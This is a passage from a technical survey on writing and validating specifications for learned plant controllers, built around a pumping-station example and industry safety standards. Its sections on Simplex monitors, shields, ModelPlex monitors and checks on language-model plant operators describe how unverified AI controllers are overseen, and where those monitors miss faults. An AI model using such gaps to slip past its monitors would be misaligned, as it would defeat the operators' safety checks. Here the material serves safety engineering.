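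Engineers can also test a specification by changing outputs directly, without using the program. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automatic check found that an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists have elements in common. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that this method can go wrong when several outputs are acceptable. A change may turn one good output into another, and the check then wrongly counts it as a flaw that the specification accepts the new output. Plants nearly always have many acceptable outputs, as with the pump that starts after four minutes.

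A small proof can also serve as a test. RiSE MSR's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) suggests taking one concrete case and trying to prove the expected result from the specification alone. For the station, the engineer would take the rainy night above and try to prove that the basin doesn't overflow. The attempt fails, which shows that the pump rule alone doesn't guarantee that requirement.

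### Comparing independent versions

Groote and Volk recommended that independent teams write requirements for the same system. Language models make it easy to produce two or even thirty versions, so several researchers have studied how reliably agreement between versions indicates that they say what was meant.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had pairs of models formalize the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as age limits. When the same model wrote both versions, they agreed in 59.3% of the usable cases. The strongest pair of models agreed in only 34.4% and contradicted each other in 42.7%. These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are, because Maji told one model to stick to the wording and the other to infer what the doctors meant. Two engineers might differ in the same way. In an earlier setup, both models started from the same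 list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 cases passed at the first attempt. This agreement meant very little, since neither model had read the original text.

Models also tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to specify a program that finds the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is none. Five versions were correct, but eight shared an error that let the program always return −1, so a vote would have chosen an incorrect version. They therefore have the model write each specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and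 42.9% over the best alternative.

But two specifications written from the same text will share whatever the text omits. Two engineers who read in the manual that the sensor measures the water level will write the same false assumption, in any language. If one read the manual and the other interviewed the night shift, their specifications would disagree, and the disagreement would reveal the problem with the foam. For a plant, varying the source of information is probably more useful than varying the author.

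### Language models as authors of specifications

Lahiri calls the translation of what users mean into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and argues that it will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or just more plentiful. He considers validation the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. His evidence that models can help is encouraging but modest. Specifications written by models caught one in eight of the real errors in a collection from large Java projects. He lists side effects, concurrency and changes to existing systems among the open problems, and a plant controller involves all three.

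The quality of such specifications is also hard to measure. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for 164 small programs by trying to prove that they accept correct outputs and checking that they don't accept altered ones. The best model's specifications passed for 28% of the programs. However, when Yang and colleagues applied only the proof step to specifications that experts had written and reviewed, just 30% passed, mainly because the proofs were too difficult for the model attempting them. The 28% therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs as much as the quality of the specifications.

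Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied a situation closer to that of an existing plant by giving models a written requirement together with a program that might be wrong. Three models each wrote specifications for 903 faulty programs, and only about a quarter of each model's specifications matched the requirement. Between 4% and 9% of the faulty programs passed verification against the model's specification. In more than half of these cases, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

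A plant owner replacing an old controller might well ask a model to derive the specification from the old control program and the manual, which could turn old faults and forgotten workarounds into requirements. Wang and colleagues also found that when the programs were correct, specifications derived from the code alone passed verification more often than those that also drew on the requirement. An engineer who judges models by the number of successful proofs would thus favor those that copy the code.

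None of these experiments used today's strongest models, and Wang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning. Newer models will probably make fewer translation errors, but they still can't translate a fact that appears in neither the code nor the manual.

Human reviewers also miss errors, which is a reason to combine methods. *AuXSpec* (2026) had experts review 300 of its own reference problems and confirmed errors in 22. Of 14 problems with errors in the specification, only three were caught by both the reviewers and the attempts at proof.

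### Is there a complete specification to find?

All of these methods compare a specification with what somebody meant. Mike Dodds of Galois, an American company that does formal verification for clients, doubts that there is always something definite to compare it with. He argues in his 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist* that for most systems, nobody could write a precise and coherent specification of everything the system should do.

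Dodds thinks formal specifications work best when they are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, when the system is clearly separated from its surroundings, when designers and users agree on the specification, and when it stays much the same as the system changes. Compilers and cryptographic libraries fit this description, but the PDF format does not, even though it has a maintained standard. Programs that open PDFs try to repair faulty files in different ways, so the same file can mean different things in different programs. Dodds says most files in a large collection are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, and the result matches neither what existing programs do nor what people agree they should do.

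Dodds also reports that when he asks clients whether a system should allow some behavior, they often say they haven't thought about that situation. The Dutch experts told Groote and Volk much the same about the traffic lights at the locks. Interviews and boundary cases can't recover a decision that nobody has made, although they can prompt somebody to make it. Dodds says that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," even though he, like ARIA in its program, expects AI to make proofs easy to produce.

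One reply is that safety doesn't require a complete specification. An engineer can prove that a pumping station's basin doesn't overflow without defining a perfectly run station. The software newsletter Computer Things goes further and counts a single test as a specification if someone can check it and it changes only when the requirements do. Dodds largely accepts this. He gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program has no memory errors but leaves open what else it does. He thinks most systems have some core behavior that people can specify.

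At the pumping station, the reply works well for the requirement that the level never exceeds 5 m. This requirement is simple, everyone agrees with it, and it will still apply after the pumps have been replaced several times. The earlier proof of it took only a few lines. But a complete account of good operation would have to state how much electricity a gentler flow is worth and when the operator should telephone the treatment works. Her answers would differ from her colleagues' answers, and probably from her own a year later.

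But partial properties can conflict. At the Brazilian nuclear plant, one partial safety property blocked a cooling circuit above 34 bar, and the automation enforced it while the crew was trying to cool the reactor. The overflow limit and the flow limit conflict in the same way on a rainy night. Somebody has to decide which property takes priority, and the specification should include that decision even if it includes nothing else about good operation. A learned controller can also satisfy a short list of properties while using up the unwritten margins.

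The larger difficulty is in the domain assumptions, which can be long even when the requirement is short. The proof that the basin stays below 5 m depends on someone raking the leaves off the screen and on a dairy's cleaning schedule. Dodds's clear line between a system and its surroundings is missing here, and the dairy can change its schedule without telling anyone at the station.

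## Monitoring assumptions while the plant runs

Engineers can't list every domain assumption before a controller goes into service, but software can check the listed ones while the plant runs. If a check fails early enough, a simpler controller or a person can take over. This helps only if the plant's sensors measure the right quantities and the backup controller or person can still handle the situation.

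### The Simplex architecture and shields

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which has two controllers and a runtime monitor that switches control of the plant between them. The main controller performs well but comes with no guarantee, while the fallback controller is simple enough to trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to engineers who wanted to test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update them without shutting the system down.

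The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) bases the timing on the fallback's region of attraction, which is roughly the set of states from which the fallback can bring the system back to normal. The fallback takes over when more time under the main controller would risk leaving that region. In the basin with one pump, the fallback could run the pump, which works from any level up to 5 m. The monitor would switch to the fallback above 4.4 m, the threshold already in the specification. If an engineer calculates the region too cautiously, the fallback takes over on ordinary nights and the learned controller saves less electricity.

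A shield corrects single actions instead of taking over the loop. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields that monitor or correct unsafe actions to enforce rules written in temporal logic. If the network leaves the pump off at 4.5 m, a shield turns it on for that minute, and the network controls it again at the next reading. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project in ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, plans a related "gatekeeper" for learned controllers that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. The outputs it lists so far concern the controllers, not the gatekeeper.

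Either arrangement lets engineers use a network they can't verify. Zheng and colleagues see Simplex as a way to combine earlier work, since testing supplies the monitor's thresholds and verification supplies the properties to check. But the verified parts still depend on the model of the plant, so a shield that turns the pump on can't prevent an overflow when leaves clog the screen.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

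A proof applies to the running plant only while the plant behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to turn this condition into a formula that a computer can check at every step. Its example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a flow f, which is negative when water leaves. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. The level changes at the rate f, and a prover can show that it always stays between 0 and m.

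ModelPlex takes the proved model and asks whether at least one run of it leads from the last measured state to the present one. Write x⁺ and f⁺ for the new level and flow, and t⁺ for the time since the last decision. In differential dynamic logic, the question is

⟨tank⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

Nobody can prove this in advance, because the answer depends on the measurements. The prover simplifies it as far as it can, until only arithmetic remains:

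−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

During operation, a program only has to insert the measured numbers into the formula. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this as a proof done mostly ahead of time, with measurements filling in the parts that link it to reality. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive measurements satisfies the formula, the current state is safe too. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose f, so the controller can be a neural network.

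The method produces three kinds of monitor:

- A model monitor compares consecutive measurements, as above, and detects a plant that no longer behaves like the model.
- A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuator and replaces a bad one.
- A prediction monitor checks whether a limited deviation from the model could make the plant unsafe before the next decision.

The basin has no inflow meter, so its model monitor must allow for any inflow i from 0 to 0.5 m³/s. If the pump has run for the whole minute between readings h and h⁺, the model requires that

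h⁺ = h + (i − 0.6) × 60 / 50 for some i between 0 and 0.5

Eliminating i gives h − 0.72 ≤ h⁺ ≤ h − 0.12, so with the pump on, the level must fall by at least 0.12 m a minute. On the night of the clogged screen, it rises by 0.12 m a minute. If the water was at 5 m, the next reading is 5.12 m and the monitor raises an alarm. The water is then 0.38 m below the top of the wall and, at that rate, will reach it in about three minutes.

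An ordinary alarm set at 5 m would have gone off at the same reading, so the model monitor has no advantage in this worst case. If the trouble starts lower, at 4.5 m, the monitor raises an alarm at 4.62 m, with seven minutes left, while the ordinary alarm goes off only when the reading reaches 5.10 m, with just over three minutes left. Mitsch and Platzer object to monitoring the requirement itself because the plant is already unsafe when the check fails.

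### What the readings can hide

The monitor knows nothing about leaves or foam. It can therefore detect causes that nobody anticipated, but only if they produce readings that the model rules out:

| Situation at the basin | Change in the reading after a minute | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves on the screen, inflow 0.5 m³/s | Up 0.12 m | Yes |
| Leaves on the screen, inflow 0.2 m³/s | Down 0.24 m | No |
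| Worn pump moving 0.55 m³/s, inflow 0.5 m³/s | Down 0.06 m | Yes, though the basin is still safe |
| Foam freezes the reading while the pump runs | None | Yes |
| Foam freezes the reading while the pump is off | None | No |

In the second row, a clean pump with an inflow of 0.4 m³/s would give the same reading. Leaves could collect through a dry week, and the alarm would come only when it rained. A flow meter behind the pump would reveal the problem on the first day. The last row is the most dangerous, because the model also predicts an unchanging level when the pump is off and no water is coming in. The controller would leave the pump off and the basin would fill.

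Measurement error weakens the check further. If each reading can be wrong by 0.15 m in either direction, the change between two readings can be wrong by 0.3 m. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm only if the level appears to rise by more than 0.18 m in a minute. The level in the clogged basin rises by 0.12 m, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings might miss the clog.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) analyze this weakness in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. They propose carrying forward bounds on the true value, so that each new reading must be consistent with all the earlier ones. After three minutes, the model requires the water level to have fallen by at least 0.36 m, but in the clogged basin it has risen by 0.36 m. Measurement error can no longer explain the difference, so the alarm goes off by then at the latest. But the water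 may already be at 5.36 m, with little more than a minute left. The method also assumes that sensor error never exceeds the stated tolerance, but the error of a sensor under foam does exceed it.

### A fallback that relies on the same pump

If a monitor rejects a command, the fallback can replace it before it affects the plant, but a deviation in the plant itself can be measured only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can recover from a bad command. Their result for plant deviations is weaker because it holds only within the model and only if the fallback intervenes when the deviation starts.

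At the basin, the proved fallback is to run the pump, which the main controller is already doing. The fallback also relies on the assumption that has just failed, that the pump moves 0.6 m³/s. A prediction monitor would help a little. If an engineer allows for a pump that moves as little as 0.4 m³/s, the water could rise by 0.12 m in the next minute even with the pump on, so the monitor would raise an alarm at any reading above 4.88 m. The engineer can allow for a weak pump without knowing about leaves, but has to decide how weak. A very generous allowance makes the fallback take over more often. With no limit on the deviation, *ModelPlex* can offer only the earliest possible response, with no guarantee that it will be enough.

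Engineers often try to make the fallback independent of the main controller. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants the dominant concern about common-cause failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defense is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor over plain duplication. Even when the fallback is a separate component, engineers still have to examine several things, including shared sensors, power supplies, communication, timing and failure modes, according to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026).

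Using different designs doesn't protect against a wrong assumption that both teams share, such as a pump capacity taken from the same data sheet. A more independent fallback for the basin would be a float switch that closes the inlet gate, since it uses neither the pump nor the ultrasonic sensor. But closing the gate makes sewage back up in the pipes upstream, and someone has to know how long those pipes can hold it. A pumping station has no safe state as simple as that of a car, which can usually stop when its software is in doubt.

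### Checking neural certificates during operation

A monitor can also check a part of the proof that took too much computation to finish beforehand. Neural barrier certificates are hard to verify over a whole region of states, so Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check them only for states the system may soon reach. Their monitor doesn't need access to the controller. At every step, it calculates which states the system could reach within a set time, given the limits of the system's actuators. If any of these states is unsafe, the monitor checks whether the certificate's conditions hold along the boundary between the current state and the unsafe ones.

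They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 100 milliseconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, an ordinary verifier had produced no answer after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

The monitor's results depended heavily on how far ahead it looked. For a 16-layer certificate known to be wrong, it found a violation in only 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, but in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues add that a system already near the edge of its safe region may not leave enough time for a fail-safe response. Their monitor also uses the model of the system to calculate which states the system can reach. At the basin, that model would assume the pump moves 0.6 m³/s, so the monitor could expose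 a bad certificate but not a clogged screen.

### Language models as operators of a simulated chemical plant

An unverified controller may also do an operator's work. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had language models respond to faults in a simulated acetone plant. Eight ordinary control loops run the process, and 11 independent interlocks override all other commands when a variable reaches its limit. Six of them also stop the plant. The language model works above these layers. It can change setpoints and the feed rate, start a standby pump or request measures such as emergency cooling, but can't bypass an interlock.

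The plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios when nobody intervened. Vyas and Mercangöz then compared several ways of checking the model's proposals before execution. A second call to the same model could judge the proposal, a simulation could play it forward for 30 minutes, or fixed rules could check its evidence, authority and procedure. These are the numbers of scenarios that still ended in a stop:

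| Language model | No check | Second call as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Starting a standby pump was generally enough when a single pump had failed. The baseline was an empty control room, so the results don't show whether the agents did better than human operators. The checks mattered most for the weakest model and for the version that could keep intervening. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

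In one scenario, a vessel that collects condensed liquid began to leak. Without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the liquid level, so the control loop drained the vessel faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. The new setpoint was within its permitted range, so the command looked legitimate. The simulation led to a better plan, which cut the feed and kept enough liquid in the vessel until the leak ended. In separate tests, more background information and a larger model didn't consistently prevent such mistakes.

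The simulation in these tests was an exact copy of the plant and started from its true state, so it couldn't contain a false assumption. The interlocks also acted on true values, even when a scenario included a faulty sensor. The tests paused the plant while the language model chose an action. With Mistral and the simulation check, a decision took 405 seconds on average. In the fastest scenario, the plant stops about 414 seconds after the fault, and detecting the fault takes part of that time. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules took 28 seconds. These are all small models, and current ones would probably choose better actions, but a real plant would still keep running while they chose.

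In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action tested could keep the plant within its limits. The appropriate response was to escalate, which in most plants means calling an operator.

### Handing control back to operators

Designers often name a person as the last fallback, and official guidance tends to ask for one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem with this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the situations the designers couldn't solve. Operators also have to take over when something is already going wrong, which calls for more skill than routine control, yet a successful automatic system gives them very little practice.

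*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how people cope when automatic control fails. It analyzed 87 people operating a simulated formaldehyde plant. In two simpler scenarios, they had to restore the pressure in a tank after a controller or a nitrogen supply failed. In the hardest, the reactor risked overheating and alarms flooded the screen. Participants had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes, the time a field operator was expected to need to fix the cooling.

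One group had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and gave a short list of steps. In the simpler scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with only on-screen procedures and prioritized alarms. In the alarm flood, it acknowledged more alarms but showed no other significant advantage. Prioritizing the alarms reduced errors during the flood, compared with a group that received all alarms unsorted. With just over 20 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects.

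The participants in the study by Amazu and colleagues were mostly engineering students, with an average age of 25. Each fault began 60 seconds into the test, so they had been watching for a minute and knew something was about to happen. An operator who has watched a learned controller run well for a year has less reason to expect a fault. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* notes that people become less cautious with machines as they get used to them, and that a system which shares control with a person should take that person's ability and fatigue into account. The study is therefore better evidence about tools for operators than about how well an operator takes over after months of inactivity.

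At the basin, three minutes is probably not enough time for any operator. She has to notice the alarm, decide whether to believe it and work out that the pump is weak. She might close an inlet gate from the control room, but she could not drive to the station and rake the screen. "An operator restores the flow within three minutes of the alarm" would be another domain assumption, and most likely a false one. If the controller normally kept the water near 3 m, she would have almost 20 minutes after the same alarm.

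### Knowledge lost through lack of practice

Bainbridge also distinguished the skill of controlling a process from knowledge of how it behaves. People acquire that knowledge by acting on the process and seeing the result, and they remember what they use often. She pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who bring experience that their successors will lack.

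This matters particularly when the specification is incomplete. A specification that omits the foam does little harm as long as the night operator still distrusts a frozen reading. When she retires, the same omission can do more harm, because her replacement has only the screen and the manual.

The record of the operator's knowledge also shrinks, because she intervenes manually less often and interviewers have less to ask her about. Amazu and colleagues write that plants log such interventions but rarely analyze them. The best time to go through those logs with the operators is therefore before the new controller starts, while they still remember why they intervened.

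Plants can slow the loss by having operators run the process by hand at regular intervals or practice for unusual nights on a simulator. Manual shifts give up some of the savings and carry risks. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automatic systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act. That investment is hard to defend in a budget, since two years without trouble looks like a reason to train people less.

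Alarms from a runtime monitor can help preserve knowledge if engineers investigate their causes. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision. After the night of the clogged screen, an engineer could add the leaves to the domain assumptions, require weekly inspections in autumn and install a flow meter behind the pump. If the station's staff simply reset the alarm because the level has come down again, then the following autumn the model will still contain a pump that always moves 0.6 m³/s.

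## How safety standards deal with incomplete requirements

Before a plant puts a new controller into service, its owner usually has to convince an outside party, such as an insurer, regulator or certification body, that the controller is safe enough. Safety standards describe the work and documents this requires. The committees that write the standards know that requirements are often incomplete, and most standards include a procedure for finding what is missing. How well the procedure works at a particular plant depends heavily on who takes part.

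### What a certificate attests

A certificate states that an assessor examined a product or development process and found it met a named standard, for a stated use and often at a stated level of rigor. Suppose the computer that runs the pumping station's control loops has a certificate for IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The assessor checked how the manufacturer designed and tested the computer, but has never seen the station. The manufacturer's safety manual lists the conditions under which the certificate applies, such as a temperature range and an interval between tests. These are domain assumptions, and whoever installs the computer has to make sure they hold.

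A certificate for a whole system covers more than one for a component, because the assessor also looks at the system's hazards and requirements. But IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and people can judge whether a risk is tolerable only if they have identified it.

### Hazard analysis and integrity levels in IEC 61508

Process plants, railways and carmakers have adapted IEC 61508 to their own industries. The standard mainly covers safety functions. A safety function brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when there is a risk of a particular hazardous event. A float switch that closes the station's inlet gate when the water reaches 5 m would be a safety function.

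The engineers have to find the hazardous events first. Process companies usually do a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a small team goes through the plant's drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. The team combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level, and asks what could cause each deviation. "More level" in the basin should lead to a discussion of the pump and the level sensor. Someone from operations normally takes part, so this is the best chance to get the foam into the requirements. But the plant's owner chooses that person, and a day-shift manager may never have seen the foam. A HAZOP, like STPA, has no step that would reveal this.

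Next, the team estimates how often each event threatens and how often people could tolerate it. Suppose the town would accept an overflow once in 500 years, and the station's records show that the water reaches 5 m once every ten years. The float switch may then fail with a probability of at most

(1/500) / (1/10) = 0.02

or one in 50 of the times the station needs it. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, a SIL 2 function between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and so on up to SIL 4. The float switch therefore needs SIL 1.

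But the records already reflect the night operator's work. If the foam would fill the basin about once a year without her, the switch can be allowed to fail at most one time in 500, which requires SIL 2. The team could instead count her as a safeguard in the calculation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that relates IEC 61508 to AI, notes that functional safety explicitly includes non-technical measures. By convention, analysts seldom credit a person's response to an alarm with more than a tenfold reduction in risk, which is what she achieves here. Including her means that the owner, who would otherwise rely on her without knowing it, has to train her replacement or recalculate if she leaves.

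The SIL also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The standard's tables of recommended methods include formal proof from SIL 2 upwards, with the strongest recommendation at SIL 4. Formal proof counts as evidence that the software meets its requirements. But if nobody in the HAZOP mentioned surges to the treatment works, no safety function addresses them, whatever the SIL of the float switch.

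### Requirements and software in aircraft

Aircraft developers separate validation from verification more strictly than developers in most other industries. They follow ARP4754B, guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems from SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment, which treat the validation of requirements as a separate process. Engineers have to show that the requirements are correct and complete, list the assumptions behind them and justify each one by analysis, simulation, testing, comparison with earlier aircraft or expert judgment. The amount of work depends on the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Pilots and mechanics can contribute what they know in the reviews, and the developer has to invite them. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice*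 (2026) adds recommendations on areas that may need explaining before engineers can apply them.

A different standard, DO-178C, covers the software. Developers check that the software requirements follow from the system requirements, that the code follows from the software requirements, and that tests cover those requirements. They do not have to check whether the system requirements are right. But if they add a requirement that doesn't come from the system requirements, they must report it to the people who assess the aircraft's safety.

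The braking logic at Warsaw falls on the boundary between verification and validation. The software followed its conditions exactly, so there was no error for software verification to find. Those conditions assumed that an aircraft on the runway soon has weight on both landing gears. Checking that assumption was a matter for validation, and a pilot used to crosswinds could have questioned it.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use proof instead of many reviews and tests, for instance to show that a routine gives the right result for every permitted input. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual routines with proofs for parts of the A380's software. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and developers must justify the assumptions behind each proof, such as the range of an input. They must also still run some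 tests on the actual computer. Proof cannot replace validating the system requirements, although attempting a proof may expose a weak assumption, as it did on the Flushing line.

Proof could be more useful for neural networks than for ordinary code. Developers of conventional software measure which parts of the code their tests exercise, and keep testing until they reach the required coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. A proof over a whole range of inputs, like the one for the basin's two-neuron network, avoids this problem. But DO-178C and ARP4754 also rest on the assumption that people have specified the system's behavior explicitly, and the paper notes that learned systems don't fit that assumption.

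### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) attributes these hazards to "functional insufficiencies", which can be performance limits, such as a sensor's detection limits, or insufficiencies in the specification. These insufficiencies lead to hazardous behavior only under certain "triggering conditions". In these terms, the ultrasonic sensor's trouble with foam is a performance limit, and the dairy's tank rinsing is the triggering condition. The missing rule about surges is an insufficiency in the specification.

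The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They use expert analysis, accident data, simulation and test drives, and they continue to collect evidence once the cars are on the road.

Simulation alone may not find enough of these scenarios. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers formalized 20 requirements for it and checked them both by proof and with runtime monitors. Experiments on a physical testbed then showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not fit the hardware's limits.

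Collecting evidence in operation works better for cars than for plants. If a system runs for T years without a hazardous event, engineers can say with 95% confidence that such events happen at most about 3/T times a year. To show that the basin overflows less than once in 500 years, they would need 1,500 years without an overflow. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulates that much driving in about four months, although carmakers need to show far lower rates. The pumping station adds only one year of evidence each year, and records from other stations may not include any with a dairy.

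A plant's owner can ask everyone who runs the plant, which no carmaker can do with its drivers. Whether a scenario counts as unknown depends on whom the developers have asked. The night operator deals with the foam routinely but the engineer doesn't know about it, so an hour's interview would move it into the known group. A trial might not reveal it, since she would prevent the overflow as usual. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles and requires their manufacturers to search for unknown scenarios, but a plant's owner could use the same method voluntarily.

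### The semantic gap

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a complete specification for a system that makes its own decisions. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. The paper attributes this gap to the complexity and unpredictability of both the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

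The transfer of decisions matters most at the pumping station. As long as the night operator decides what to do about the foam, nobody needs to specify it. When a controller takes over, the specification has to cover whatever she would have judged for herself, including what to do when no option is completely safe. Somebody also has to specify her new task of supervising the controller.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the problem of incomplete requirements. Developers can train a network on examples of a task they couldn't specify, but they then have to demonstrate that the learned behavior matches their intention. In their example, a network puts the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 83%. In the next video frame, which looks almost the same to a human viewer, the probability drops to 26%, below that for a road sign, and it is hard to tell why.

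Developers can narrow the gap left by incomplete requirements in several ways, each with a drawback. They can restrict the system to conditions they understand well, such as certain stretches of highway in limited weather. They can also confine machine learning to small, well-defined tasks and check its results by other means, which requires more components. At the station, the owner could let the learned controller run only in dry weather outside the leaf season, but would lose most of the savings.

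The semantic gap overlaps with the specification gap but is slightly narrower. The false pump capacity doesn't fit the definition of a semantic gap very well, because nobody had an intention about leaves on the screen. The false capacity is a mistake about the world, and it would remain even if the engineers had written down everything they wanted.

### AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO/IEC's technical report, also known as TR 5469, gives no binding requirements. It offers a way to sort uses of AI by their influence on safety. The examples here apply its levels to the pumping station:

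| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions | A network decides when to close the inlet gate |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no decisions | A network looks for faults in the float switch |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model helps write the gate's control program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller runs the pump |
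| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A model in the office forecasts electricity prices |

A learned controller backed by a conventional safety system would normally be at level C. This seems to be the arrangement at the Fadhili gas plant, where the existing safety functions stayed in force. One example of level C in ISO/IEC is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A controller that fills the basin to 5 m to save electricity would do this. The float switch might have to close the gate several times a year instead of once in ten years, and the calculation behind its SIL would no longer apply.

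The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods. A deep neural network is likely to be in Class II or III, although the software library that runs it may be in Class I. For levels A to C, the report offers no set of requirements for Class III technology and allows learning only during development, so a controller that keeps learning in the plant would have to be at level D.

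According to ISO/IEC, the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification in machine learning, so no one can trace a behavior to an individual statement, and "what is not in the data cannot be learned." Operators' knowledge therefore has to reach the developers as data, for instance as recordings of Thursday nights with the foam labeled. This knowledge is also hard to add later. Engineers could add a rule for foam to a conventional program and test it separately, but adding nights with foam to a network's training data may also change what the network does on rainy nights.

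Developers should look for possible causes of drift, meaning changes after which the training data no longer match the plant. The report's examples include the seasons, process changes and a replacement sensor with different characteristics. The developers are responsible for this analysis, but the station's staff know when the sensor will be replaced.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this material into requirements and guidance. *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the proposal's comment page at the British standards body BSI, explains that the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. Owners would therefore still carry out a HAZOP or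 similar study, which would remain the main way for operators to contribute. The work isn't finished. ISO/IEC records show that Part 3, which contains examples of application, was at the committee draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends deriving safety requirements for AI from several sources, including insufficiencies that people discover while the system is operating. At a plant, an operator's report that the system behaved strangely one night could then lead to a new requirement, provided somebody passed it on to the developers.

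### ED-324 for learned systems in aircraft

Aviation's equivalent is ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

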